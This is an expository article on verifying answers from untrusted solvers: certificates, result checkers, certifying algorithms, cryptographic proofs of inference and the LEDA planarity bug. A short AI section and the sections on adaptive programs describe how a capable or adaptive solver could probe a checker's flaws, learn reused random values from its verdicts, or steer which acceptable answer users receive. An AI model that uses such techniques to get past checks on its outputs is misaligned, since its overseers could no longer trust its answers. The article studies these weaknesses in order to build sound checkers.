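# Checking the answers of untrusted solvers: result checking, certifying algorithms, proof-carrying code, translation validation and AI

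## Background: trusting an answer without trusting its source

A computer program that returns an answer usually gives its user no way to tell whether the answer is right. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have worked on solving this by adding a second, much smaller program that checks each answer and accepts or rejects it. If the checker works properly, nobody has to trust the original program, which can stay large, complicated and possibly faulty. Researchers have built such checkers for graph algorithms, logic problems, compilers, code sent over a network and mathematical proofs. The answers can also come from a person or an AI system.

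The *solver* is the untrusted source of the answer. The *checker* is the trusted program that checks the answer against a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as correct or safe, and accepts or rejects it. Many solvers also supply a *certificate*, extra data that the checker can use to confirm the answer; some papers call this a witness. Without any of this, a user is "at the mercy of the program", according to *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a long survey of programs that supply certificates.

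### Finding an answer and checking it

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society without speaking. He wrote out the value of 2⁶⁷ − 1, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Both calculations gave 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the two factors, but he convinced the audience in a few minutes. *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) tells the story and compares the mathematician to a salesman, who may work overtime to prepare the pitch but needs only one multiplication to persuade each customer.

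The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking its factors is much wider at modern sizes. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a well-known list of factoring challenges. Claude helped by coordinating computing capacity and found no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Anyone who doubts the record can multiply the factors on a laptop in a fraction of a second, and this check doesn't depend on what Claude did or how well the processors worked.

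A checker that only multiplied the two factors would also accept 1 and the original number, which gives the user no new information. The specification therefore has to require that both factors be greater than 1, and that they be prime if the user wants prime factors.

Nobody has proved that finding factors must be slow; people consider it hard because the methods they have tried are slow. For methods that use no randomness, the best proved upper bound on the time to factor a number N was roughly the fifth root of N until Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved a bound that grows more slowly than any fixed root of N. Multiplying the factors to check them is still far faster than that, but the value of a check depends on this difference in speed, which can shrink as solvers improve.

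Now suppose the solver reports that a number is prime, meaning that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. The simplest test is trial division by every prime up to the number's square root. If one of them divides the number, anyone can check that divisor, so it serves as a certificate that the number is composite. If none does, trial division leaves no such certificate, because the result is a claim about every candidate divisor. The glossary entry *certificate of primality* notes that a user who wants to verify the result would have to repeat all the work. For a number of the size Cole factored, that means more than half a billion divisions.

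Sometimes a theorem lets the solver support its answer with another object that could not exist if the answer were wrong. Pratt found such an object for primes. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, which are all ten non-zero remainders. This cannot happen with a composite number. If the powers of some number reach a remainder of 1, none of them shares a factor with the composite, so the remainders that do share a factor with it never appear.

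The checker only has to confirm that 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, and that 2⁵ and 2² do not (they leave 10 and 4). The exponents 5 and 2 are 10 divided by each of its prime factors, 2 and 5. Since the argument relies on 2 and 5 being prime, the certificate for 11 contains a certificate for each of them, built in the same way. Pratt proved that the full certificate for a prime p needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines. The certificate for 474,397,531 takes 23. When Pratt wrote, nobody knew an efficient and fully reliable test for primes. Such tests exist now, so the construction matters less for primes than as a pattern for turning a "no" into something a checker can examine.

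This division of labour is older than Pratt's paper. Edmonds (1965), in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, called it the "principle of the absolute supervisor". An assistant has to split the columns of a matrix into as few groups as possible, where the columns in each group must be linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). The assistant returns k groups, and the supervisor needs to know that k − 1 would not have been enough. Edmonds proved that whenever k is the minimum, the matrix contains a set of more than (k − 1) × r columns, where r is the largest number of columns in that set that can be independent of one another. Each group can hold at most r columns from the set, so k − 1 groups cannot hold them all. The supervisor only has to check r and count the columns in the set. Edmonds added that the assistant "might have to kill himself with work",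 and that a good certificate does not guarantee a good way of finding it.

Some "no" answers are harder to check. If a logical formula can be made true, a list of values for its variables shows it, but if it cannot, the shortest known proof may be enormously long. For years, model checkers, which are programs that search a design for violations of a stated property, had a similar problem. When they found a violation, they usually returned a run of the design that anyone could replay, but they returned no evidence when they found none. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) showed how to extract a proof in that case too, with some extra effort.

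### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) define the arrangement in general terms. A specification is a set of pairs (x, y), where y is an acceptable output for input x. The solver receives x and returns y together with a certificate w. The checker is a function V(x, y, w) that returns true or false, and the user accepts y only if it returns true.

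Sorting a list of numbers shows how a certificate can make an answer easier to check. The specification has two clauses: the output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the numbers of the input. Without the second clause, a solver could return a row of zeros. Checking the order takes one pass through the list, but checking that the numbers are the same is, in general, about as hard as sorting them. So the solver also supplies a certificate that gives the input position of each number in the output. The checker goes through these positions once, comparing the numbers and marking each position as used, and rejects the answer if the numbers differ or a position comes up twice. Namjoshi and Zuck added this certificate to a textbook sorting program with two extra lines of pseudocode, then proved the checker correct by machine. The certificate depends only on the specification, not on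 how a program sorts, so the same checker works for every sorting program that supplies one.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever certificate comes with it. In the notation above, if V(x, y, w) is true, then (x, y) belongs to the specification. A checker is *complete* if every correct answer has a certificate that the checker accepts. Pratt proved both properties for certificates of primality, showing that every prime has one and no composite number does.

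Namjoshi and Zuck treat soundness as essential and completeness as desirable. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. If a checker rejects a correct answer, the user loses that answer and the time spent on it, but can ask again or try another solver. Accepting a false answer is more dangerous, because the user then acts on it with more confidence than before and sees no reason to look further. McConnell and colleagues conclude that the user should reject an answer if its certificate fails, even though the answer may be right and only the certificate faulty. This assumes that the user can do without an answer. A program that steers an aircraft must act every fraction of a second, so a rejection is harmless only if a safe fallback is ready.

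Completeness means that a certificate exists, but a solver may be unable to find it. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of deciding whether a given program ever stops. If it does, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, since the checker can run the program for that many steps and see that it stops. But no general method can compute that number, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

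Soundness depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to guarantee that an answer is right. For Cole's factors, the base is small, consisting of the multiplication and the specification of what a factor is. If a computer does the multiplying, the base also includes the program, the compiler that translated it and the processor that runs it. For Pratt's certificates, it also includes the theorem about remainders, and a user who has never seen the theorem has little reason to be convinced by 23 lines of arithmetic. McConnell and colleagues insist that the checker should be simple and that the user should also find it easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer.

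The arrangement shrinks the trusted base but does not eliminate it. According to Nokia's *Self Certifying Compilers* (2019), the slides of a talk, the trusted base for compilers falls from a few million lines of code to a few thousand. Rousseau's factoring result is a more recent case. Its proof runs to about 35,000 lines in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by machine, and appeared before any explanation written for human readers. Someone who trusts Lean and its standard library of mathematics needs to read only the 13 lines that state the theorem. Those lines are the specification, and Lean cannot check whether they express what the reader had in mind.

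Checkers can have bugs too. Namjoshi and Zuck concede that it is hard to imagine a trusted core that is fully trustworthy and can perform every check. They suggest giving the same certificate to several separately written checkers, which is possible because the certificate does not depend on any one of them. I am cautious about how much this helps, because separately written checkers can share a mistaken specification, and their agreement would not reveal it.

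### Testing, proving and checking

Programmers have two older ways of gaining confidence in a program. One is testing, which means running the program on selected inputs whose right answers are already known. Testing finds many errors, but it establishes nothing about untried inputs, and most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all. McConnell and colleagues cite the Pentium bug, in which Intel released a widely sold processor in the 1990s that returned wrong results for certain divisions.

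Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than any number of tests and holds as long as the program stays unchanged, but it takes a lot of work. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a 1,000-line component of the LLVM compiler system whose correctness proof ran to about 10,000 lines and took more than a person-year of expert work. Strictly speaking, the compiler, operating system and processor need proofs too, as McConnell and colleagues point out, and the programming language needs an exact mathematical definition, which many popular languages lack.

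Checking guarantees less than verifying a program and more than testing it. A successful check establishes that the answer to a particular input is correct, and every run is checked, including those on inputs no tester thought of. For the same kind of compiler component, a version that produced certificates needed about 200 extra lines of code and three person-weeks. However, the solver may still fail on the next input, even a similar one, and the user then gets a rejection instead of an answer. The check also has to run every time, while a program needs to be proved correct only once.

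Proving a program correct also requires having its code and being able to reason about it, while a checker needs only the input, the output and the certificate. This difference matters most when the solver is hard to understand. Mehlhorn, in slides for a talk also called *Certifying Algorithms*, notes that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker. McConnell and colleagues add that the user may be unable to understand the solver's method.

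### The question about AI

That last feature makes the arrangement interesting for AI. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes machine-learning systems that produce certificates along with their results, and several researchers have proposed accepting only checked outputs from systems more capable than their users. People might then be able to use such a system without establishing its goals. In principle, a sound checker rules out wrong answers whatever the solver's goals are. But a capable AI might search for flaws in the checker, which an ordinary faulty program does not do. When many answers meet the specification, the AI also chooses which of them people get. And much of what people want from AI has no precise specification to check against, a case that Namjoshi and Zuck list among the open problems of their field.

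## Result checking: Blum and Kannan's programs that check other programs

The certificates of Pratt and Edmonds come from solvers that return more than an answer. Most programs return only an answer, and their users often cannot change them. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan 1989; journal version 1995) showed that a checker can sometimes work from answers alone if it can make random choices and run the program again on other inputs. Computer scientists call such a checker a *result checker*.

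### What a result checker must do

Let f be the function that a program P should compute. A user has an input x and the output P(x), and wants to know whether P(x) = f(x). The result checker receives x and a whole number k, which sets how much certainty the user wants. It may run P on x and on any other inputs, but it sees only the outputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition. For every program P that always halts, every input x and every k, two conditions must hold:

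- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).
- If P is wrong on x, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

For k = 20, the probability of a wrong verdict in either case is below one in a million. *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* (Rubinfeld, 1996) notes that this probability comes only from the checker's coin tosses. The guarantee therefore holds on every input.

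The two conditions don't determine the verdict when P is right on x but wrong on some other input, so the checker may output either one. CORRECT therefore supports only the answer to x. BUGGY means that P has a fault somewhere, perhaps in one of its answers to the checker's extra questions. In the vocabulary of the previous section, a result checker is sound except with probability 2^(−k), but it is guaranteed to accept right answers only from programs that have no faults.

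These conditions alone would allow a useless checker, a second program for f whose output the user compares with P's. The user would then have to trust the second program, and Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, points out that its programmers are likely to repeat the mistakes in P. The theory therefore requires the checker's own running time, excluding the time P spends on the checker's calls, to grow more slowly than the running time of any program that computes f. Where nobody knows the fastest possible running time, Kompella and Adleman require only that the checker be faster than the best known method. A checker that obeys the rule can't be computing f on its own, so it must work differently from P, and Rubinfeld observes that most checkers found under the rule are also simpler.

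### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard example of a checker in 1977, before the definition existed. A program receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C as their product. The checker picks a random vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then computes A(Br) and compares it with Cr. If C = AB, the two vectors are always equal, so if they differ, C is wrong.

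Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about three million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 60 million.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. If r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects the answer.

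A single round detects a wrong product with probability at least one half, regardless of the size of the matrices or the error. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a non-zero entry, say d, in row i and column j. With every other entry of r fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of (AB − C)r by d, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. Since each round chooses r independently, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 2^(−20), or one in 1,048,576.

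### Checking whether two graphs are the same

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs G and H are *isomorphic* if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. When Blum and Kannan wrote, nobody had an efficient algorithm that decided this for every pair of graphs, but they found an efficient checker for any program meant to do so.

Suppose first that P outputs "isomorphic". The checker then uses P to find the renaming. It attaches a small distinctive structure to a vertex of G as a mark, marks a vertex of H in the same way, and runs P on the marked graphs. If P outputs "no", the checker moves the mark in H to another vertex and tries again. If P outputs "yes", the checker keeps that pair and repeats the process for the next vertex of G with a different mark. Either this produces a complete renaming, which the checker can verify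 line by line, or P outputs "no" for every candidate for some vertex, which contradicts its earlier answer. A wrong "isomorphic" cannot pass, because the checker accepts that answer only after verifying a renaming.

If P answers "not isomorphic", the checker has no renaming to find. Instead, it tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the chosen graph's vertices at random, and runs P to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. A correct program answers yes when the coin chose G and no when it chose H. If G and H are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so P's answer matches the coin with probability one half. A wrong "not isomorphic" passes 100 rounds with probability 2^(−100).

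The definition's speed rule excludes the time spent on calls to P, and finding a renaming for two graphs of 1,000 vertices can take about half a million of these calls.

### Repairing a program that is mostly right

For some functions, a program that is wrong on a few inputs can be used to correct its own answers. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld invented the method, and Warmbrand explains it with the function f(x) that gives the remainder when x is divided by a fixed number R. This function is *linear*, meaning that the remainder of a sum equals the sum of the remainders, minus R if the remainders add up to R or more. The inputs run from 0 up to a large multiple of R, where addition wraps round to 0.

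Suppose that P is wrong on 1% of inputs and the user's x is one of them. Running P on x again would repeat the mistake, so the corrector picks a random input x₁, sets x₂ = x − x₁, and adds P(x₁) and P(x₂). Taken separately, x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be any input, so each call has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the sum is right with probability at least 98%. The corrector repeats this with new random splits and returns the most common result. The chance that most results are wrong is at most about 0.12% with three splits and about one in 37 million with 11.

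The calculation assumes that P is right on most inputs, and a *self-tester* establishes this without a trusted program to compare with. It picks x₁ and x₂ at random and tests whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂). A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs fails at most 3% of these rounds, since each round involves three calls. The tester also compares P(z + 1) with P(z) + 1 for random z, because a program that always returns 0 would pass every round of the first test. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved the converse, which is harder: a program that passes nearly every round of both tests must agree with f on nearly every input.

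The tester may pass or fail a program whose error rate falls between two thresholds. For multiplication modulo R, Warmbrand gives a tester that very probably passes programs wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails those wrong on at least 1 in 16. A program wrong on 1% of inputs could get either result, but if it passes, the corrector still works, because it tolerates errors on up to 1 in 16 inputs.

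For an error probability of one in a million, Warmbrand's formulas require about 17,500 rounds of the linearity test, each with three calls to the program. The user runs this test once per program. Correcting a single answer then takes 166 rounds of four calls each.

### Programs that adapt to the questions

Blum and Kannan's definition treats P as a fixed function, which always returns the same output for the same input, regardless of earlier questions. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary program with a bug, but it fails for a solver whose output can depend on earlier questions, as a language model's can within a conversation. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) addresses how to check such *adaptive programs*.

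Freivalds' test works as well against an adaptive program, because the checker draws r after the program has returned C and does not call the program again. The proof does not depend on how the error arose, so it also covers deliberate errors.

The order of these two steps is essential, because a solver given r = (1, 0) in advance could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. Extra vectors help little if the solver has them in advance too. When the matrices have more than 20 columns, some wrong C passes all 20 rounds, because a row of errors with more than 20 entries can always be chosen so that it is non-zero but gives 0 when multiplied by each of the 20 vectors.

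Reusing r is also unsafe, even if it stays secret. A solver could submit a product with a single wrong entry, in column j. The checker accepts this product exactly when the jth entry of r is 0. By trying each column in turn, the solver could learn all of r from the checker's verdicts, and the checker would already have accepted some of the wrong products.

The graph isomorphism checker also works when the program adapts its answers to earlier questions. A renaming of the vertices is right or wrong regardless of how the program found it. In the test for "not isomorphic", earlier questions give no information about the next coin toss, so storing them doesn't improve the program's chances of passing with a wrong answer. The coin tosses must stay hidden from the program, because a program that could read them could give the expected answer every time and pass off isomorphic graphs as non-isomorphic.

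Self-testing and self-correction fail against an adaptive program. In the linearity test, the program can return arbitrary values for x₁ and x₂ and then return their sum for x₁ + x₂. During correction, it first returns a wrong answer for x. When it later receives x₁ and then x − x₁, it can choose its second output so that the two outputs add up to that wrong answer. Every split then gives the same wrong answer, so the majority vote returns it.

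One remedy is to run two copies of the program that cannot communicate. The checker sends all its queries to one copy, then sends one of them, chosen at random, to the other. The second copy's answer can depend only on that query, so a disagreement shows that the first copy adapted its answer to the other queries. The copies may share a strategy fixed in advance, as long as they exchange no messages during the check. Software can meet this condition in practice because a user can start each copy with an empty memory, but the user must also be sure that no channel connects the copies.

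### Interactive proofs and the problems that have checkers

The test for "not isomorphic" comes from the theory of *interactive proofs*, which began in 1985. In these proofs, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, which may be trying to make the verifier accept a false statement. A result checker is an interactive proof in which the program is the prover, except that the program can answer only the kind of question it was built for. The checker also only has to work against programs whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions.

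Mahmoody and Xiao (2009) state in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* that a yes-or-no problem has a result checker if and only if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have interactive proofs of this restricted kind. They also show that the restriction matters because a prover that sees the verifier's coin tosses can choose its answers to suit them, so guarantees proved for fixed functions no longer apply.

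Complexity theorists have used this route to find checkers for some very hard problems. One is computing the permanent, a sum over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix. Another is deciding whether a formula built from layers of "for every" and "there exists" is true. Any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, can be translated into such a formula. Blum and Kannan's approach also covers easier problems, the P-complete ones, which are the hardest that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. The checkers for P-complete problems run very fast on many processors at once, which researchers believe no program that solves these problems can do.

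It appears to be still unknown whether NP-complete problems, which lie between these extremes, have checkers. The best known of them is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. If a program answers yes, a checker can find a suitable assignment of values by fixing one variable at a time and running the program again. If the program answers no, the checker needs an interactive proof that no assignment exists, and the known ones require a prover that can count assignments, which seems much harder than deciding whether there is one. Blum and Kannan asked whether SAT has a checker. Mahmoody and Xiao, in a 2010 revision of their paper, reported that the question had been open for twenty years and that researchers had no common view about the answer. A theorem by Richard Beigel implies that a checker for any NP-complete problem would give a checker for all of them.

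Some problems are harder still because even a "yes" may need a certificate too long for anyone to read. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) describes how László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund dealt with these. The standard example doesn't seem to have a result checker, but an efficient randomised checker can confirm a "yes" by looking up a few entries in an enormous table. The table may contain anything, as long as it stays the same while the checker reads it.

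### Delegated computation and proofs of inference

Cryptography can hold an adaptive solver to a fixed table. The solver first publishes a short fingerprint of the whole table, called a *commitment*. When the checker asks for an entry, the solver must supply the entry along with evidence that it matches the fingerprint, so the solver cannot change entries to suit the questions. With such techniques, a client can pay a server for a computation and verify the result with far less work than the computation took.

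*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) showed that, given a suitable cryptographic assumption, every computation has a short certificate of correctness. Under a further assumption, a broader definition of checking would also cover NP-complete problems. The guarantee is weaker than that of Freivalds' test because convincing certificates for false results may exist, and the client relies on the solver lacking the computing power to find one. The trusted base therefore includes an assumption about the solver's ability, which is uncomfortable when the solver may be much more capable than the client.

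Researchers now apply delegation to *inference*, running a trained AI model on a query. A user of a cloud service can't see whether the provider ran the model it advertises or a cheaper one. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that a full cryptographic proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation it covers. One such system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a language model with 13 billion parameters.

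Their own method checks a small random sample of the work. The server commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The client picks one number in the output, recomputes it from the numbers that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Checking isolated numbers instead worked badly because two models' calculations often differ only in the late stages, so a random check of an early stage would miss the difference.

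The method is faster, but it guarantees the client only that the server did not substitute a model with substantially different behaviour. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate numbers in experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, and all of them failed. It is a conjecture that no cleverer forgery would succeed.

They also describe a version with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers give different answers, the client repeatedly halves the disputed stretch of calculation until it finds a single step on which they disagree, then checks that step itself.

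All of these methods prove that a particular model produced a particular output, but not that the output is true. An honest server can prove that it ran the model faithfully just as easily when the model miscalculates a dose, or when training has given the model goals that its users would reject. Users who check a proof of inference therefore still have to trust the model, though not the server that runs it.

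*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certifying the model's action instead. Before an AI agent approves an invoice, for example, it would have to prove that the approval meets a formal policy, such as a limit on the amount. Gabbay translates the policy into a formula that equals zero exactly when the action complies. An equality between two quantities becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A standard cryptographic system can then prove that the formula equals zero. The person checking the proof doesn't need to trust the agent or know which model it ran. Gabbay notes, however, that the certificate cannot show that the policy was the right one.

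### Result checkers in practice

*Program result-checking* (Blum and Wasserman, 1994) and *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* (Wasserman and Blum, 1997) argued for building result checkers into everyday software, to help with debugging and catch errors during use. They adapted the theory to systems that must respond quickly and to calculations with rounded decimals, where an exact comparison would reject good answers. To save time, they proposed drawing random numbers in advance and reusing them in many checks. Their main example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Reusing random numbers is safe when a program's errors don't depend on them, as with an ordinary bug, but an adaptive solver could learn them from the checker's verdicts, as in the attack on a reused r.

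The conference paper appeared in November 1994, just as the Pentium division bug was becoming news. On affected processors, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Multiplying the full result by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small, so a single multiplication and a comparison would have caught the error. Intel estimated that only about one random division in nine billion went wrong, which helps explain why testing missed it. Self-correction suits such a rare fault, because multiplying both numbers by the same random factor leaves the quotient unchanged, apart from rounding, and almost certainly avoids the bad cases.

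Kompella and Adleman saw this reach as an advantage of result checking, since one check covers the software, operating system and hardware together. But in the Pentium example, the check would have run on the same faulty chip and worked only because the chip multiplied correctly.

Programmers did not widely adopt program checking. More than two decades after Blum and Kannan's first paper, Gyurova's *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* (2015) repeated a remark that program checking was often "a theoretical curiosity". Part of the reason may be that each function needs its own checker. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers had designed checkers for specific functions, using the mathematical properties of each.

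Running time is another likely reason. The speed rule concerns how running time grows as inputs get larger, so a checker can satisfy it and still be slow at the sizes people use. Kompella and Adleman designed a checker for raising a number to a large power modulo another number, the central operation of RSA encryption. The number of multiplications it needs grows only with the logarithm of the exponent's length. But for a 2,048-bit exponent and k = 20, its main loop runs more than 2,400 times, with several multiplications and several calls to the program in each pass. Computing the power directly takes at most about 4,100 multiplications, so at this size the checker takes more work than redoing the computation.

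Gyurova found a use for which checking is worthwhile. The idea was to run a solver on processors pushed beyond their rated speed, which makes them prone to silent errors, and to check the results on a slower, reliable machine. Checking was about 10,000 times faster than solving for large systems of linear equations, and 35 times faster for sorting. These checkers use no randomness and make no further calls to the solver.

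Writing correct checkers was harder than it looked. A checker that tests only whether the output is in order and whether each of its numbers occurs in the input would accept 1, 2, 2 as the sorted form of 1, 5, 2. Gyurova found similar mistakes in the examples supplied with formal verification tools, and most of the hardware errors in the sorting experiments were of this kind, with the wrong collection of numbers in the output. To catch such mistakes, Gyurova used a program to compare each checker with a reference solver on every input up to a certain size. The SAT checkers covered only formulas that some assignment makes true. Checking the others would have required a proof from the solver, and producing or checking that proof often takes longer than solving the problem.

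## Certifying algorithms: answers that come with a reason

Blum and Kannan's checkers leave the solver unchanged and test it by making further calls to it. With a *certifying algorithm*, the designer rewrites the solver to give a certificate with every answer, which the checker uses to verify that the answer is correct. The checker then makes no further calls to the solver and usually needs no random numbers. It also works against a solver that adapts its answers, because it accepts an answer only if the certificate proves it. The drawback is that the designer has to change the solver, and must first find a kind of certificate that exists for every correct answer.

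McConnell and colleagues also say that Blum and Kannan allow the checker to be any reasonably fast program and assume that it is correct. McConnell and colleagues instead assume that programmers get only the simplest tasks right, so they want checkers that are short and obviously correct.

### Two colours or an odd cycle

A graph is *bipartite* if someone can colour its vertices red and blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or an *odd cycle* (a loop with an odd number of edges) if the answer is no. An odd cycle rules out such a colouring because colours must alternate around a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours.

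Take a graph with vertices 1 to 6 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–5 and 4–6. The usual algorithm colours vertex 1 red and works through the vertices in order, giving each vertex's uncoloured neighbours the opposite colour. Vertices 2 and 3 become blue, 4 and 5 red, and 6 blue. The algorithm then checks the edges and finds that 4–5 joins two red vertices, so the answer is no.

The certifying version also records where each vertex got its colour. It follows these records back from both ends of the bad edge, from 4 to 2 to 1 and from 5 to 3 to 1. The two routes and the edge 4–5 form the loop 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, which has five edges. The number of edges is always odd, because vertices of the same colour have routes that are both even or both odd in length, and the bad edge adds one to their total. If the routes meet before they reach the start, the solver drops the part they share. Without the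 edge 4–5, there would be no bad edge, and the colouring would be the certificate for a yes.

The checker verifies a colouring by looking at each edge once. For a loop, it confirms that the edges belong to the graph, join end to end and are odd in number. The user doesn't need to know that every graph that isn't bipartite contains an odd cycle, because that theorem is needed only for completeness. Soundness follows from the remark about alternating colours. For many certificates, soundness is similarly easy for the user to understand, while completeness is hard for the designer to prove. For a class called perfect graphs, the completeness result remained a conjecture for more than 40 years.

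### A matching that nobody can improve

Testing whether a graph is bipartite is easy even without a certificate. Certificates help more when the solver is complicated. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as it can from a list of possible couples. If clients are vertices and possible couples are edges, the service wants the largest *matching*, where a matching is a set of edges that share no vertices.

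Suppose a dating service has six clients. H could go out with P, Q or R, and any two of R, S and T could go out together. A solver returns the matching H–P and R–S, which leaves Q and T without a date. The service wants to know whether three dates were possible.

The certificate gives each vertex a number, such that every edge either touches a vertex numbered 1 or joins two vertices with the same number, which must be 2 or more. Edmonds proved that such a numbering limits the size of every matching. Edges in a matching share no vertices, so at most n₁ of them touch a vertex numbered 1, where nᵢ is the count of vertices numbered i. Every other edge in the matching joins two vertices with the same number i, so for each i there are at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ of these, half the count rounded down. A matching therefore has at most n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + … edges.

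In the example, H gets 1, the trio R, S and T get 2, and P and Q get 0. The limit is 1 + ⌊3/2⌋ = 2, so three dates are impossible. The checker must confirm that the matching is valid, that its size equals the limit and that the numbering obeys the rule. In LEDA, a widely used software library, the solver takes 280 lines of code and the checker 26. Proving that every largest matching has such a numbering is hard, but the user can ignore that proof.

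Many certificates for optimal answers come from *linear programming duality*. Suppose a user wants to make x + y as large as possible, where 2x + y ≤ 4, x + 2y ≤ 5 and neither number is negative. The solver returns x = 1 and y = 2, for a total of 3. As a certificate, it supplies a multiplier for each limit, here one third for both. Multiplying the limits by one third and adding them gives x + y ≤ 3, so no allowed values give a larger total. Commercial solvers work with rounded decimals, so their results may be slightly off. The checker can take from the solver only which limits the answer meets exactly, and recompute the answer and the multipliers in exact fractions.

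A claim that an answer is optimal has two parts, that the value is achievable and that nothing beats it. *The Refutation Gap*, a 2026 paper on finding programs of minimum size, notes that one well-known line of heuristics supports only the claim that a size is achievable. *Guaranteed indirect delivery in directed networks* (2026) studies a graph problem where one example proves that a value is achievable, but ruling out better graphs takes an exhaustive search. The paper requires a proof that the search covered every case and was right to discard the branches it skipped, rather than relying on the search program's report, and uses the proof assistant Lean to check certificates.

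### The planarity bug in LEDA

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began LEDA, the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms, in 1989. Two years later they added a test for whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn without edges crossing. The test used an algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan that was known to be correct, and Mehlhorn and Näher tried their program on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed some days to find the bug.

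The error came to light because the researcher happened to have a certificate, the drawing. Other users who got the answer "non-planar" had nothing to examine. McConnell and colleagues add that users accepted such answers from the faulty program partly because they knew that its algorithm was correct. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check.

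Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra vertices along the edges, and this pattern serves as the certificate. One pattern has five vertices, all joined to one another. The other has two groups of three vertices, with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other.

Euler's formula shows why nobody can draw the five-vertex pattern without crossings. In any drawing of a connected graph without crossings, the number of vertices plus the number of regions, counting the area outside, equals the number of edges plus 2. With five vertices and ten edges, the drawing would need seven regions. But each region has at least three edges on its border and each edge borders at most two regions, so ten edges allow at most six regions. A similar count rules out the other pattern.

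The simplest way to find a pattern is to remove edges one at a time, putting an edge back if the graph becomes planar without it. This method relies on the planarity test itself, which may have bugs, but the checker examines only the resulting pattern. The method was slow because it ran the test once for every edge. Mehlhorn and Näher later developed one whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. *An Implementation of the Hopcroft and Tarjan Planarity Test and Embedding Algorithm*, by Mehlhorn, Mutzel and Näher, describes a program that justifies both of its possible answers.

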